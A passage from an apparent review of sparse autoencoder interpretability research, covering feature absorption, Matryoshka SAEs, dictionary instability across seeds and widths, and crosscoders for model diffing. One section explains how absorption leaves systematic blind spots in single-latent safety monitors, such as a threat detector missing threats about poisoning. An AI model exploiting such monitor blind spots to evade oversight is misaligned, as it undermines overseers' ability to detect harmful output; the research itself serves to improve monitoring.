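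For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the network's activations at the word's token, using 80 per cent of the words for training and the rest for testing. They then compared the probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it. No SAE matched the probes on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. First-letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be precise but miss many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to catch more words but also fire on wrong ones. The best-scoring L0 differed between letters.

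One SAE from layer 3 had a latent, number 6510, that looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on the token "short", although the S probe classified this token correctly and the model could name its first letter. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its cosine similarity with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does when active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

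The researchers then tested whether the model used that contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over the other letters, and no other latent had a comparable effect. Ablating latent 1085 had no significant effect once they had removed its component along the probe direction. The S direction was therefore present in the activation on "short", and the model relied on it to answer. A claim that the model represents "starts with S" only where latent 6510 fires would reflect an artifact of the dictionary.

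The ablation also answers the objection readers made to the experiments on composed latents, that activations alone cannot decide between two sets of features, because it shows how later layers use the vector. Those layers respond to the vector's S component on "short", and that component is a separate part of the activation whether or not it has its own active latent there.

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues first identify the main latents for a letter. They add latents to a small probe one at a time, as long as each addition raises F1 by more than 0.03. Next they collect words on which all the main latents are inactive but the full probe is correct. On those words they estimate the effect of ablating each active latent, measured on the correct letter's logit minus the average logit of the other letters. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine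 similarity with the probe above 0.025 and leads the next latent by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is

absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, and varied widely between letters, with no clear pattern across layers. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including L1, TopK and JumpReLU designs. Changing the width or the L0 could reduce it but not remove it.

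A wider dictionary has more specific latents, which can absorb a general one. In a paper discussed below, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues later traced an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent.

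The absorption rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption, where the main latent fires weakly, and cases in which several latents share the S direction. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because, by about layer 18, attention has copied the first letter from the word's position to the position where the model answers. Ablating anything at the word's position then has little effect, even if absorption continues there. Chanin and colleagues chose their thresholds by inspecting examples, though they report that a range of values would give similar results. Spelling is also an unusual kind of hierarchy, with many common tokens under each letter, so the rates may not carry over to other concepts.

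### Benchmark scores and a second meaning of the word

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, includes an adapted version of the metric. It keeps the first-letter task but also detects partial absorption and cases with several absorbing latents. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, it replaces the ablation with a direct calculation of how much each latent contributes to the probe direction. In the version that Chanin and colleagues describe, a latent with activation z and decoder direction d contributes the share

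z · ⟨d, p⟩ / ⟨x, p⟩

of the network's activation x along the probe direction p. The calculation is fast and works at every layer. But it shows only that the latent contains the S direction, whereas the ablation also showed that the network used it.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the score with ten S words. If the S latent is inactive on three of them and other latents supply the missing direction on all three, the score is 30 per cent. A second score, the absorption fraction, covers cases where the general latent still fires but more weakly than usual. Researchers can use these scores to compare many dictionaries, but small differences may not be meaningful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that, for most of the scores it audited, the training seed mattered more than the difference between similar SAE designs. It did not audit the absorption score,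 because that score diagnoses one fault and is not meant to measure overall quality.

Some papers use "absorption" for something else. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, the term refers to a single latent for a parent concept replacing the latents for its children. Their model writes each child direction as the parent direction plus a part of its own with length α. Suppose k children of one family are active at once and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents then cost kλ and reconstruct the activation exactly. One parent latent costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k. The parent latent is at least as cheap when

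λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.25 and three active children, the threshold is 0.375.

The formula agreed closely with a direct comparison of costs on synthetic data, and trained TopK SAEs came close to the predicted transition in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from real language models is less direct. In SAEs for Pythia-160m, similarities between decoder directions and directions for families of nouns followed the predicted ordering. The researchers dropped their preregistered measure because it mostly reflected family size, but they settled on its replacement before testing it on unseen families.

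In absorption as Chanin uses the term, the general latent misses specific cases, while the specific latents keep working. The merging that Zhang and colleagues describe preserves the general latent but loses the distinctions between the children. Their formula also gives a single latent no advantage when only one child is active, as with one word such as "snake". A result about one effect is therefore not evidence about the other.

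### Feature splitting and the word "during"

Absorption is a variant of feature splitting, in which one latent divides into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, as happened with base64 text. Chanin and colleagues found a harmless example of splitting in which one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". A probe that used both latents had an F1 about 0.08 higher than a probe that used one. Neither latent covers the letter alone, but a researcher who finds both can combine them. With absorption, one latent still seems to cover the whole concept, so the researcher has no apparent reason to look for the other parts.

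Splitting is harder to detect when nobody knows the parts in advance. For example, Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single latent was active on all twelve. A researcher who finds a latent that promotes "during" on one prompt, then sees that it is inactive on another, might conclude that the model produces the word differently there.

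That conclusion could be true, but the same observation would result if the network used one mechanism on all twelve prompts and the dictionary split it among latents for narrower contexts. To tell which explanation is right, one could take the direction that promotes "during" on the first prompt and remove it from the original network's activations on the second. If "during" then becomes less likely, the network was using that direction there too, even though the latent was inactive.

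### What a single-latent monitor misses

Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most where people need a latent to track a behaviour completely, such as bias or deception. Suppose a company monitors a chatbot with one latent labelled "threats of violence", which fires on 95 per cent of threats in a test. If the misses were random and independent, the monitor would miss all four threats in a four-threat conversation with a probability of 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. But misses caused by absorption are not random. If a latent for poisoning has absorbed the threat direction, the monitor misses all four threats in a conversation about poisoning someone. The latent could still score 95 per cent if the test contained few such conversations.

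Adding more latents to the monitor helps only if someone knows which ones to add. In the first-letter experiments, once the probe included the main latents for a letter, each further latent typically raised F1 by less than 0.01. Absorbing latents often respond to variants of only one word, so each covers few of the exceptions. A larger dictionary may be worse for monitoring, because absorption rates rise with width.

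Interventions can fail unevenly too. Chanin and colleagues tried to change which first letter Gemma-2-2B named for a word by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs, the edit had a substantial effect on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off a letter's latent does nothing on a word where it was already inactive. But the experiment did not isolate the cause. Someone who switched off a latent to remove a concept and checked only that latent's top examples could wrongly believe the concept was gone.

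### Checking with a probe and an ablation

A linear probe trained at the point in the network that the dictionary reads can find inputs that a latent has missed. On held-out inputs, the researcher lists the cases where the probe detects the concept but the latent is inactive. These cases are candidates for absorption, but the latent may have missed them for other reasons.

The next step is to remove the probe direction from the original network on those inputs. If p is the probe direction with length one and m is the average value of ⟨x, p⟩ on inputs without the concept, the altered activation is

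x′ = x − (⟨x, p⟩ − m) · p

This sets the activation along p to the level it usually has when the concept is absent and leaves everything else unchanged. If behaviour that depends on the concept changes, and shifts of equal size along random directions have much less effect, there is good evidence that the network was using the information. The latent's inactivity is then evidence only about the dictionary.

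The benchmark's sharing formula can show which latents, if any, carry the information. If one or two specific latents supply most of the probe direction, absorption is the likely explanation. If none do, the concept may be in the reconstruction error, in which case looking for an absorbing latent would be pointless.

Ablating latent 1085 came close to this test. Chanin and colleagues inserted the SAE into Gemma-2-2B together with its reconstruction error, so the network received its original activation until they switched the latent off. Removing the probe direction directly also avoids the need to find the absorbing latent first.

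A probe without an ablation cannot establish that the network uses what the probe detects. Activations contain much information that never affects the network's output, and a classifier trained on labels can still pick it up. The probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, an S probe could learn a list of common S words, so the test words must differ from the training words. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network has a single unit for the concept, since several features could together make it readable along one direction.

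If other features overlap with the probe direction, ablating it disturbs them too, so a change in behaviour may have a different cause. Repeating the ablation on inputs without the concept and on unrelated tasks helps to check for this. A null result is also ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. In Gemma-2-2B after layer 17, for example, a probe may still find the first letter at the word's position, but ablating it there has little effect because attention has already moved the information to another position.

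### Matryoshka SAEs

Another approach is to change the training objective so that absorption raises the reconstruction error. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, do this by arranging the latents in a fixed order with several cut-off points m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ. If x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, the main part of the loss is

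‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(mₙ)‖²

The first latents have to reconstruct activations without help from the later ones, so training favours general concepts for those positions.

Suppose the S latent comes before a cut-off and the snake latent after it. If both fire on "snake", the shorter reconstruction contains s but lacks n, for a squared error of 1. If the snake latent absorbs s, the shorter reconstruction contains neither, for a squared error of 2. The full reconstruction is exact in both cases. If we add an L1 penalty, absorption reduces the penalty on this input by 0.59λ but raises the squared error by 1, so it lowers the loss only if λ is above about 1.7. In an ordinary SAE, absorption would lower the loss at any λ above zero.

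This protection works only if a cut-off falls between the two latents. If both lie before the first cut-off, every reconstruction can use both, and absorption again doesn't make any reconstruction worse. Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed cut-offs and cut-offs drawn at random for each training batch. Random cut-offs will sometimes separate any given pair, but rarely if the two latents are close together in the order.

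In their toy model of hierarchical features, an ordinary SAE's general latents stopped firing when a specific feature was present. The Matryoshka SAE kept its general latents active and recovered the true directions with only slight mixing. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 of 40 had much lower absorption rates and somewhat higher reconstruction error than ordinary ones. They also did better on sparse probing and on removing chosen concepts. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) report in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that absorption also fell substantially in SAEBench's comparison, but that latents within one level can still be redundant or composed.

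The larger problem is hedging in the narrow inner dictionaries. If "snake" made up a fifth of all S words, the S latent's decoder direction would become roughly s + 0.2n. A rarer word would add a smaller component, but the direction would include small components from many words.

Which fault matters more depends on how the SAE is used. A monitor needs a latent that fires whenever the concept is present, and a slightly mixed decoder direction does it little harm. Researchers who steer a network by adding a decoder direction to its activations, or who compare decoder directions to find related concepts, may prefer an ordinary SAE whose general latent has a clean direction but sometimes fails to fire. In the toy model in *A is for Absorption*, absorption changed only the general latent's encoder and left its decoder direction correct. An inactive general latent is better evidence that a concept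 is absent in a Matryoshka SAE than in an ordinary one, but the probe is still necessary.

### Discovering concepts and ruling them out

A defender of dictionaries could reply that nobody should use them to show that a concept is absent. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish between acting on concepts that someone has already named and discovering concepts that nobody has named, and argue that the disappointing results for SAEs concern the first task. In one evaluation with 113 classification problems, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations of Gemma-2-9B. This is unsurprising, since the latents cannot contain more information than the activations they are computed from.

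A probe cannot replace an SAE for discovery, because training a probe requires labels for a known concept. Peng and colleagues describe research that uses an SAE to form hypotheses about which properties of news headlines predict clicks. Researchers can then label the headlines for a property directly and test the hypothesis without using the latent. The new labels correct for any relevant headlines the latent missed. Peng and colleagues accept that unreliable latents do direct harm in detection and steering, where no such check follows.

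Their argument works for concepts that someone notices through the dictionary. An S latent that misses "short" still suggests that the model represents first letters, and a probe can then measure how widely it does so. Peng and colleagues also point out that narrow latents can be an advantage. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, a latent for "rabbit" was active before the line that ended in the word, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. A general animal latent would have left this unclear.

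Absorption can also keep a concept from being suggested at all, and labelling cannot correct for that. Suppose headlines about protest attract more readers, but the protest latent is inactive on headlines about riots, strikes and marches because each has its own latent. The protest latent then predicts clicks less well, and the three narrower latents may each fire on too few headlines to be selected. The later test can reject a wrong suggestion, but if none of the four latents passes the selection step, nobody labels the headlines for protest and its effect on clicks is never tested.

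This limits one use that Peng and colleagues propose: finding a language model's undesirable behaviours. A latent that leads auditors to a real behaviour is useful even if it has many exceptions. An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because auditors can train probes only for behaviours they have already thought of.

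## Dictionaries that change with seed, width and further decomposition

Because of absorption, what one latent covers depends on which other latents the dictionary contains. Those latents depend on choices unrelated to the network, such as the dictionary's size and the random seed that sets its starting weights. Anyone who uses latents to describe a network therefore needs to know how much the description would change if they retrained the dictionary with a different size or seed.

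Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves no feature out) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). If an SAE's latents were canonical, retraining with another seed would give the same latents, a larger dictionary would add nothing new, and no decoder direction would break down into a few others.

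### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP layer in Pythia-160m. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 7 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents.

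Even with seven more SAEs trained from new seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as SAEs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero.

Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would fire. The latent it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer, often non-English words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably not have reported a latent for Supreme Court citations.

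For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent of them across seeds. On Pythia, the overlap fell with more latents or a higher k, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which may explain why Leask and colleagues found matches for 94 per cent of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier figures above 90 per cent came from smaller dictionaries with ReLU encoders.

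Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar decoder direction. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. Their comparison of designs, all at the same width, includes these results:

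| Dictionary | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The L1 dictionaries are the most stable but reconstruct worst, though the ranking of designs isn't settled. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that another group found TopK more consistent than L1, and that differences in the number of latents that never fire may be part of the reason.

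### What counts as a match

All these percentages depend on the similarity threshold for counting two latents as a match. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 or Pythia-160m, the best match for a random direction among tens of thousands of other random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore not due to chance, but two latents can reach it while representing different things. A composed latent with direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2 has a similarity of 0.707 with f₁, so "sidewalktree" in one dictionary would barely pass as a match for "tree" in another.

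Match rates also depend on whether the rule compares encoders. Suppose the S latent from the absorption example exists in two dictionaries, but only in the second have other latents absorbed "snake" and "short". Its decoder direction is s in both, so the decoders match perfectly. Its encoder direction is s in the first and s − n₁ − n₂ in the second, where n₁ and n₂ are the directions for the two words. These encoder directions have a similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, so Paulo and Belrose's rule would reject the pair. Leask's and Gerasimov's groups compare only decoder directions, so they would count the latent as reproduced even though it fires on different words. This may raise their figures, but their models and dictionaries also differ from Paulo and Belrose's, so the effect of the rule alone is unknown.

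The choice between one-to-one pairing and nearest-neighbour matching matters less. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same shared fraction either way, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules picked almost identical sets of matched latents.

Even under a fixed rule, the same experiment can yield different summary figures. In the 96 GPT-2 runs, an average latent had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run, but only 52 per cent of latents reappeared nearly every time. Raising the threshold lowered the stable share for every design but left their ranking broadly the same. Comparisons made under one rule are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

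### Wider dictionaries and smaller parts

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Suppose the smaller SAE already exactly reconstructs a feature f of length one. Adding a second latent for f makes the output 2f and raises the squared error from 0 to 1. If the smaller SAE had no latent for f, the same addition would lower the error from 1 to 0. The change in error therefore shows whether the larger SAE's latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacks.

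They applied this to eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs. They called latents that lowered the error "novel" and the rest "reconstruction latents", which overlap with latents already in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified each latent by its highest decoder similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. A cut-off of 0.7 separated the two groups fairly well on GPT-2, but they had to use 0.4 on Gemma, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

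The GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 novel latents compared with the one with 768. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's average squared error was 2.70 on inputs where this latent did not fire and 3.29 where it did, while the larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Even in combination, then, the smaller SAE's latents failed to capture at least some of the information. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10 per cent.

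Reconstruction latents were not always finer versions of one older latent. Some resembled several at once, which suggests that the larger SAE had composed them. To take such latents apart, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It approximates each decoder direction d as

d ≈ c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + … + constant

where the m's are the meta-SAE's own decoder directions and only a few of the weights c are above zero. They used the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE and a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, about four of them active per direction.

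One of the 49,152 latents fired on Albert Einstein. The meta-latents active for its direction were labelled as scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The Einstein latent therefore adds some of the same directions to the reconstruction as latents for other scientists or other German subjects. Such decompositions usually made sense. Given the labels of the active meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so they are not peculiar to the meta-SAE.

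The capital E does not fit with the rest of the list. A latent for "rugby" also included a meta-latent for words starting with R. Absorption would produce this, because a latent for a specific word takes over the first-letter direction. So a component of the Einstein latent may be an independent feature that the latent happens to carry, rather than part of how the network represents Einstein.

The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and the other 45 per cent could include a direction specific to Einstein. A network with its own Einstein feature, plus general features for science and Germany, could give the same result. The experiment is good evidence that the latent is not atomic, but it does not rule out a unit for Einstein in the network.

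### More training data

If dictionaries differ because training stops too early, more data should make them more alike. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens. They matched each against a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's two-sided rule. For a BatchTopK SAE with about 16,000 latents, the proportion shared with the reference was 2.2 per cent at 5 million tokens, 16.9 per cent at 25 million and 28.9 per cent at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents, it rose from 28.4 to 47.3 per cent.

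The SAEs reconstructed well long before their latents settled. At 25 million tokens, they already preserved the network's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, so anyone judging by the reconstruction score alone would have stopped training too soon.

The true agreement between independent runs may be even lower. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs, and in two of them the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. This is unlikely to happen by chance among tens of thousands of latents, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. In one of those pairs, latent 2782 fired on the word "average" and statistical expressions in the smaller run, but on mathematical formatting and code in the reference. The encoder and decoder pairings both matched these two latents, perhaps only because they had the same starting point.

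Training on more data makes dictionaries from different seeds more similar, up to a point. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap rose with training time. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues gives a reason to expect such a floor. It guarantees that dictionaries will converge as training data grows, but only if all the best solutions to the training objective contain the same directions. If different dictionaries are equally good, training runs can still produce different ones no matter how much data they use.

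### Stable subspaces under unstable latents

Different dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose part of an activation lies in a plane and points in every direction equally often. One dictionary covers the plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active latents, and their average L1 sums are the same. Yet each latent in one is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5. If two latents must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to count as a match, the dictionaries share no latents.

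Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The GPT-2 SAEs showed a similar pattern. The unstable latents' decoder directions had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they fill) of 59 to 65 per cent of the full space, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. The main directions of the unstable set in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable sets in others. So at least some of the differences between seeds arise because the runs divide the same region differently.

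This fits Olah's point that many bases can describe the same activation. That point supports claims about what the activation contains, but it doesn't support the claim that a particular latent is a unit of the network, since another seed would have produced a different latent with the same justification. The shared region is also large, at 60 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 460, so knowing that a direction lies in it narrows down the direction very little. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

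In GPT-2, unstable latents were less important on average than stable ones. They fired on an average of 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent for stable latents, and their descriptions were more often about spelling, such as words beginning with "wr". Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did much less damage to reconstruction and to the network's predictions. But these are averages over ordinary text, and a latent with little effect on average could matter a great deal on the few inputs where it fires.

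### Evidence for units that persist

Peng and colleagues, who devised the "sidewalktree" example, think the instability is compatible with a fixed set of atomic features. Their theory implies that small dictionaries recover the most common features first. If so, dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different texts, should share the common features and differ in the rare ones.

To test this, they trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger sizes. When they trained SAEs of one size on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, usually about 1 per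 cent matched.

The theory also predicts that if a general latent splits as the dictionary grows, it will come back when the dictionary grows further. In one SAE with 2,048 latents, the latent for the prefix "a" fired on only 24 per cent of inputs with the prefix "ab" and 34 per cent of those with "ap", because both had their own latents. In the largest SAEs, a latent for "a" covered its cases well again. The dip in coverage disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same k as the largest ones, so setting k too low may cause much of the splitting.

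These results make it hard to argue that SAE latents are arbitrary. But 70 per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2 per cent of the largest dictionary, and the test does not cover the rest. Also, the seed experiments used a language model's activations on single tokens, and embeddings of whole texts may not behave the same way.

The theory and the plane example may both be right about different parts of an activation. The uniqueness proof by Peng and colleagues assumes that in any small group of feature directions, none is a weighted sum of the others. Twenty features in one plane violate that assumption, because any third direction in a plane is a weighted sum of two others. The theorem therefore doesn't apply where a network packs related properties into a few dimensions.

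### Training for stability

Another response is to change the training so that separate runs agree. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict the decoder directions to weighted averages of data points:

D = WC

Here each row of D is a decoder direction, and each row of C is a data point or an average of several. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to one, so no latent can point far from the data. In practice, the rows of C are the centres of clusters in the activations, and a relaxed version lets each direction deviate from its weighted average by a limited amount. Fel and colleagues reported that the resulting dictionaries were more stable than those of ordinary SAEs.

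Brzozowski and Chung argue that the stability came from the starting point. Every archetypal run began with the same cluster centres as its decoder directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training. To test this, they gave the archetypal runs different random starts on layer 6 of Pythia-160m and measured the average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) from each decoder direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run. The distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, whereas ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.17, so the constraint had slowed convergence.

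They then started ordinary TopK SAEs from the same cluster centres. On Pythia, the distance between runs after one-to-one matching was 0.112 for these SAEs, 0.170 for archetypal SAEs and 0.200 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. The shared start therefore produced more agreement without the archetypal constraint than with it. These tests covered one layer of a small language model and images of rabbits in a vision model, with no search over settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

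Cosine similarity can also exaggerate agreement if the activations have a large mean. If every direction is the same offset plus an unrelated part of equal length, any two directions have a similarity of 0.5. On Pythia, the average similarity between cluster centres was 0.36 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation and almost zero afterwards.

Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all of its SAEs began from the same random seed, so agreement between two Gemma Scope dictionaries is weaker evidence than agreement between dictionaries from two independent runs.

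Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed about as well. But some of its latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during that training, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

### Why a reproducible latent can still be an artifact

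Changing the random seed changes where training starts but not the objective or the data, so distortions caused by the objective or the data can reappear in every run. If two features always occur together, as in the case *From Approximation to Emergence* describes, every dictionary would learn a single combined latent. Absorption also lowers the loss from any starting point, so a snake latent that contains the S direction may be stable across seeds.

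Choosing a dictionary design by its stability alone could lead to the one that distorts most consistently. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty were the most stable, but that penalty shrinks activations. Lowering k from 80 to 32 more than halved the share of unstable TopK latents, although an L0 that is too low mixes features together.

Stability across seeds carries some information. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared across seeds, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Reappearance is thus stronger evidence than a plausible description that a latent depends on something the network has learned. But it doesn't show that the latent is one of the network's real features, because a latent that combines several real features also depends on what the network has learned.

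An unstable latent may also still correspond to a real feature. A rare feature may have its own latent in some runs but be replaced by another rare feature in others. The Supreme Court latent could be an example, and training a probe on labelled citations could help show whether the network represents them.

### Retraining as a check

To use retraining as a test, a researcher has to give each run its own starting weights, for the decoder as well as the encoder, and confirm that the dictionaries differ before training. One extra run is weak evidence about a single latent. If a latent has a 50 per cent chance of reappearing in each run, five new runs will all contain it only 3 per cent of the time, so five matches are fairly good evidence that it reappears more often than not. When matching latents, the researcher should compare encoders as well as decoders, or directly compare which inputs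 the two latents fire on.

Changing only the seed tests just the effect of the starting point. Changing the width and the L0 can reveal splitting, hedging and some composed latents. Changing the training text can reveal combinations that exist only because two topics occur together in one collection. Switching from L1 to JumpReLU removes most shrinkage. But all of these dictionaries still favour sparse descriptions, so a distortion caused by sparsity itself can survive every change.

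If a latent disappears, its content may still be in the new dictionary. Let d be the old latent's decoder direction, x the original activation and x̂′ the new reconstruction. A researcher can compare ⟨x̂′, d⟩ with ⟨x, d⟩ on tokens where the old latent fired, after subtracting each quantity's average over ordinary text. If the two are close, the new dictionary still represents the content but divides it among other latents. If ⟨x̂′, d⟩ is much smaller, the content has moved into the reconstruction error, as some of "make sure" did in the smaller GPT-2 SAE.

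Claims about what an activation contains often hold when the dictionary changes, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same content. For example, the claim that a network represents the first letter of a word doesn't depend on which latent carries the letter. Claims about how many features a network has, or which ones are its smallest parts, change with the dictionary's width, so one dictionary isn't enough to support them. To support the claim that the network has a separate unit for Supreme Court citations, the latent would have to reappear in most training runs, and even then a bias shared by the runs could explain it. A missing latent is even weaker evidence, since another seed or a larger dictionary might produce it.

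An effect measured in the original network is more secure. If removing a fixed vector from the network's activations changes the output, that result holds whatever dictionary is trained later. Retraining can still change the interpretation. If the vector lies in a plane that dictionaries trained with different seeds divide differently, removing many other vectors in the plane might have had a similar effect, and the experiment gives no reason to regard this one as the network's own unit.

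## Crosscoder latents that wrongly appear exclusive to one model

Developers usually make a chat model by taking a base model, which has learned to continue text, and training it further on conversations. This further training is called fine-tuning, and model diffing is the study of what it changes inside the network. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so researchers hope the changes are few enough to examine one by one.

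A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on two models, such as a base model and its chat-tuned version. This avoids a problem with comparing SAEs trained separately on each model: SAEs also change with the seed, so a latent found only in the chat model's SAE might come from the seed. Researchers have treated a crosscoder latent as exclusive to the chat model if its decoder vector for the base model has almost zero length, but this inference is often wrong. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that most latents that looked exclusive to a chat model were not.

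### The crosscoder loss

The method comes from Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. For a base and a chat model, with both activations taken from the same layer and token, the loss is

‖x(base) − x̂(base)‖² + ‖x(chat) − x̂(chat)‖² + λ · Σᵢ zᵢ (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

where zᵢ is the activation of latent i. The decoder directions have no fixed length here, because a difference in length is what the method looks for. The product zᵢ‖dᵢ(base)‖ is the size of the latent's contribution to the base reconstruction, and likewise for the chat model. The penalty is therefore the sum of all contributions to both models.

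Lindsey's group chose to use the sum of the two decoder directions' lengths in the penalty to help find model-specific latents. They could instead have treated the two directions as one long vector and used its length, √(‖dᵢ(base)‖² + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖²). Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the sum encourages exclusive latents and that the combined length does not produce them.

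After training, researchers compare the two decoder lengths. Minder and colleagues use the score

Δ = ½ · [(‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖) + 1]

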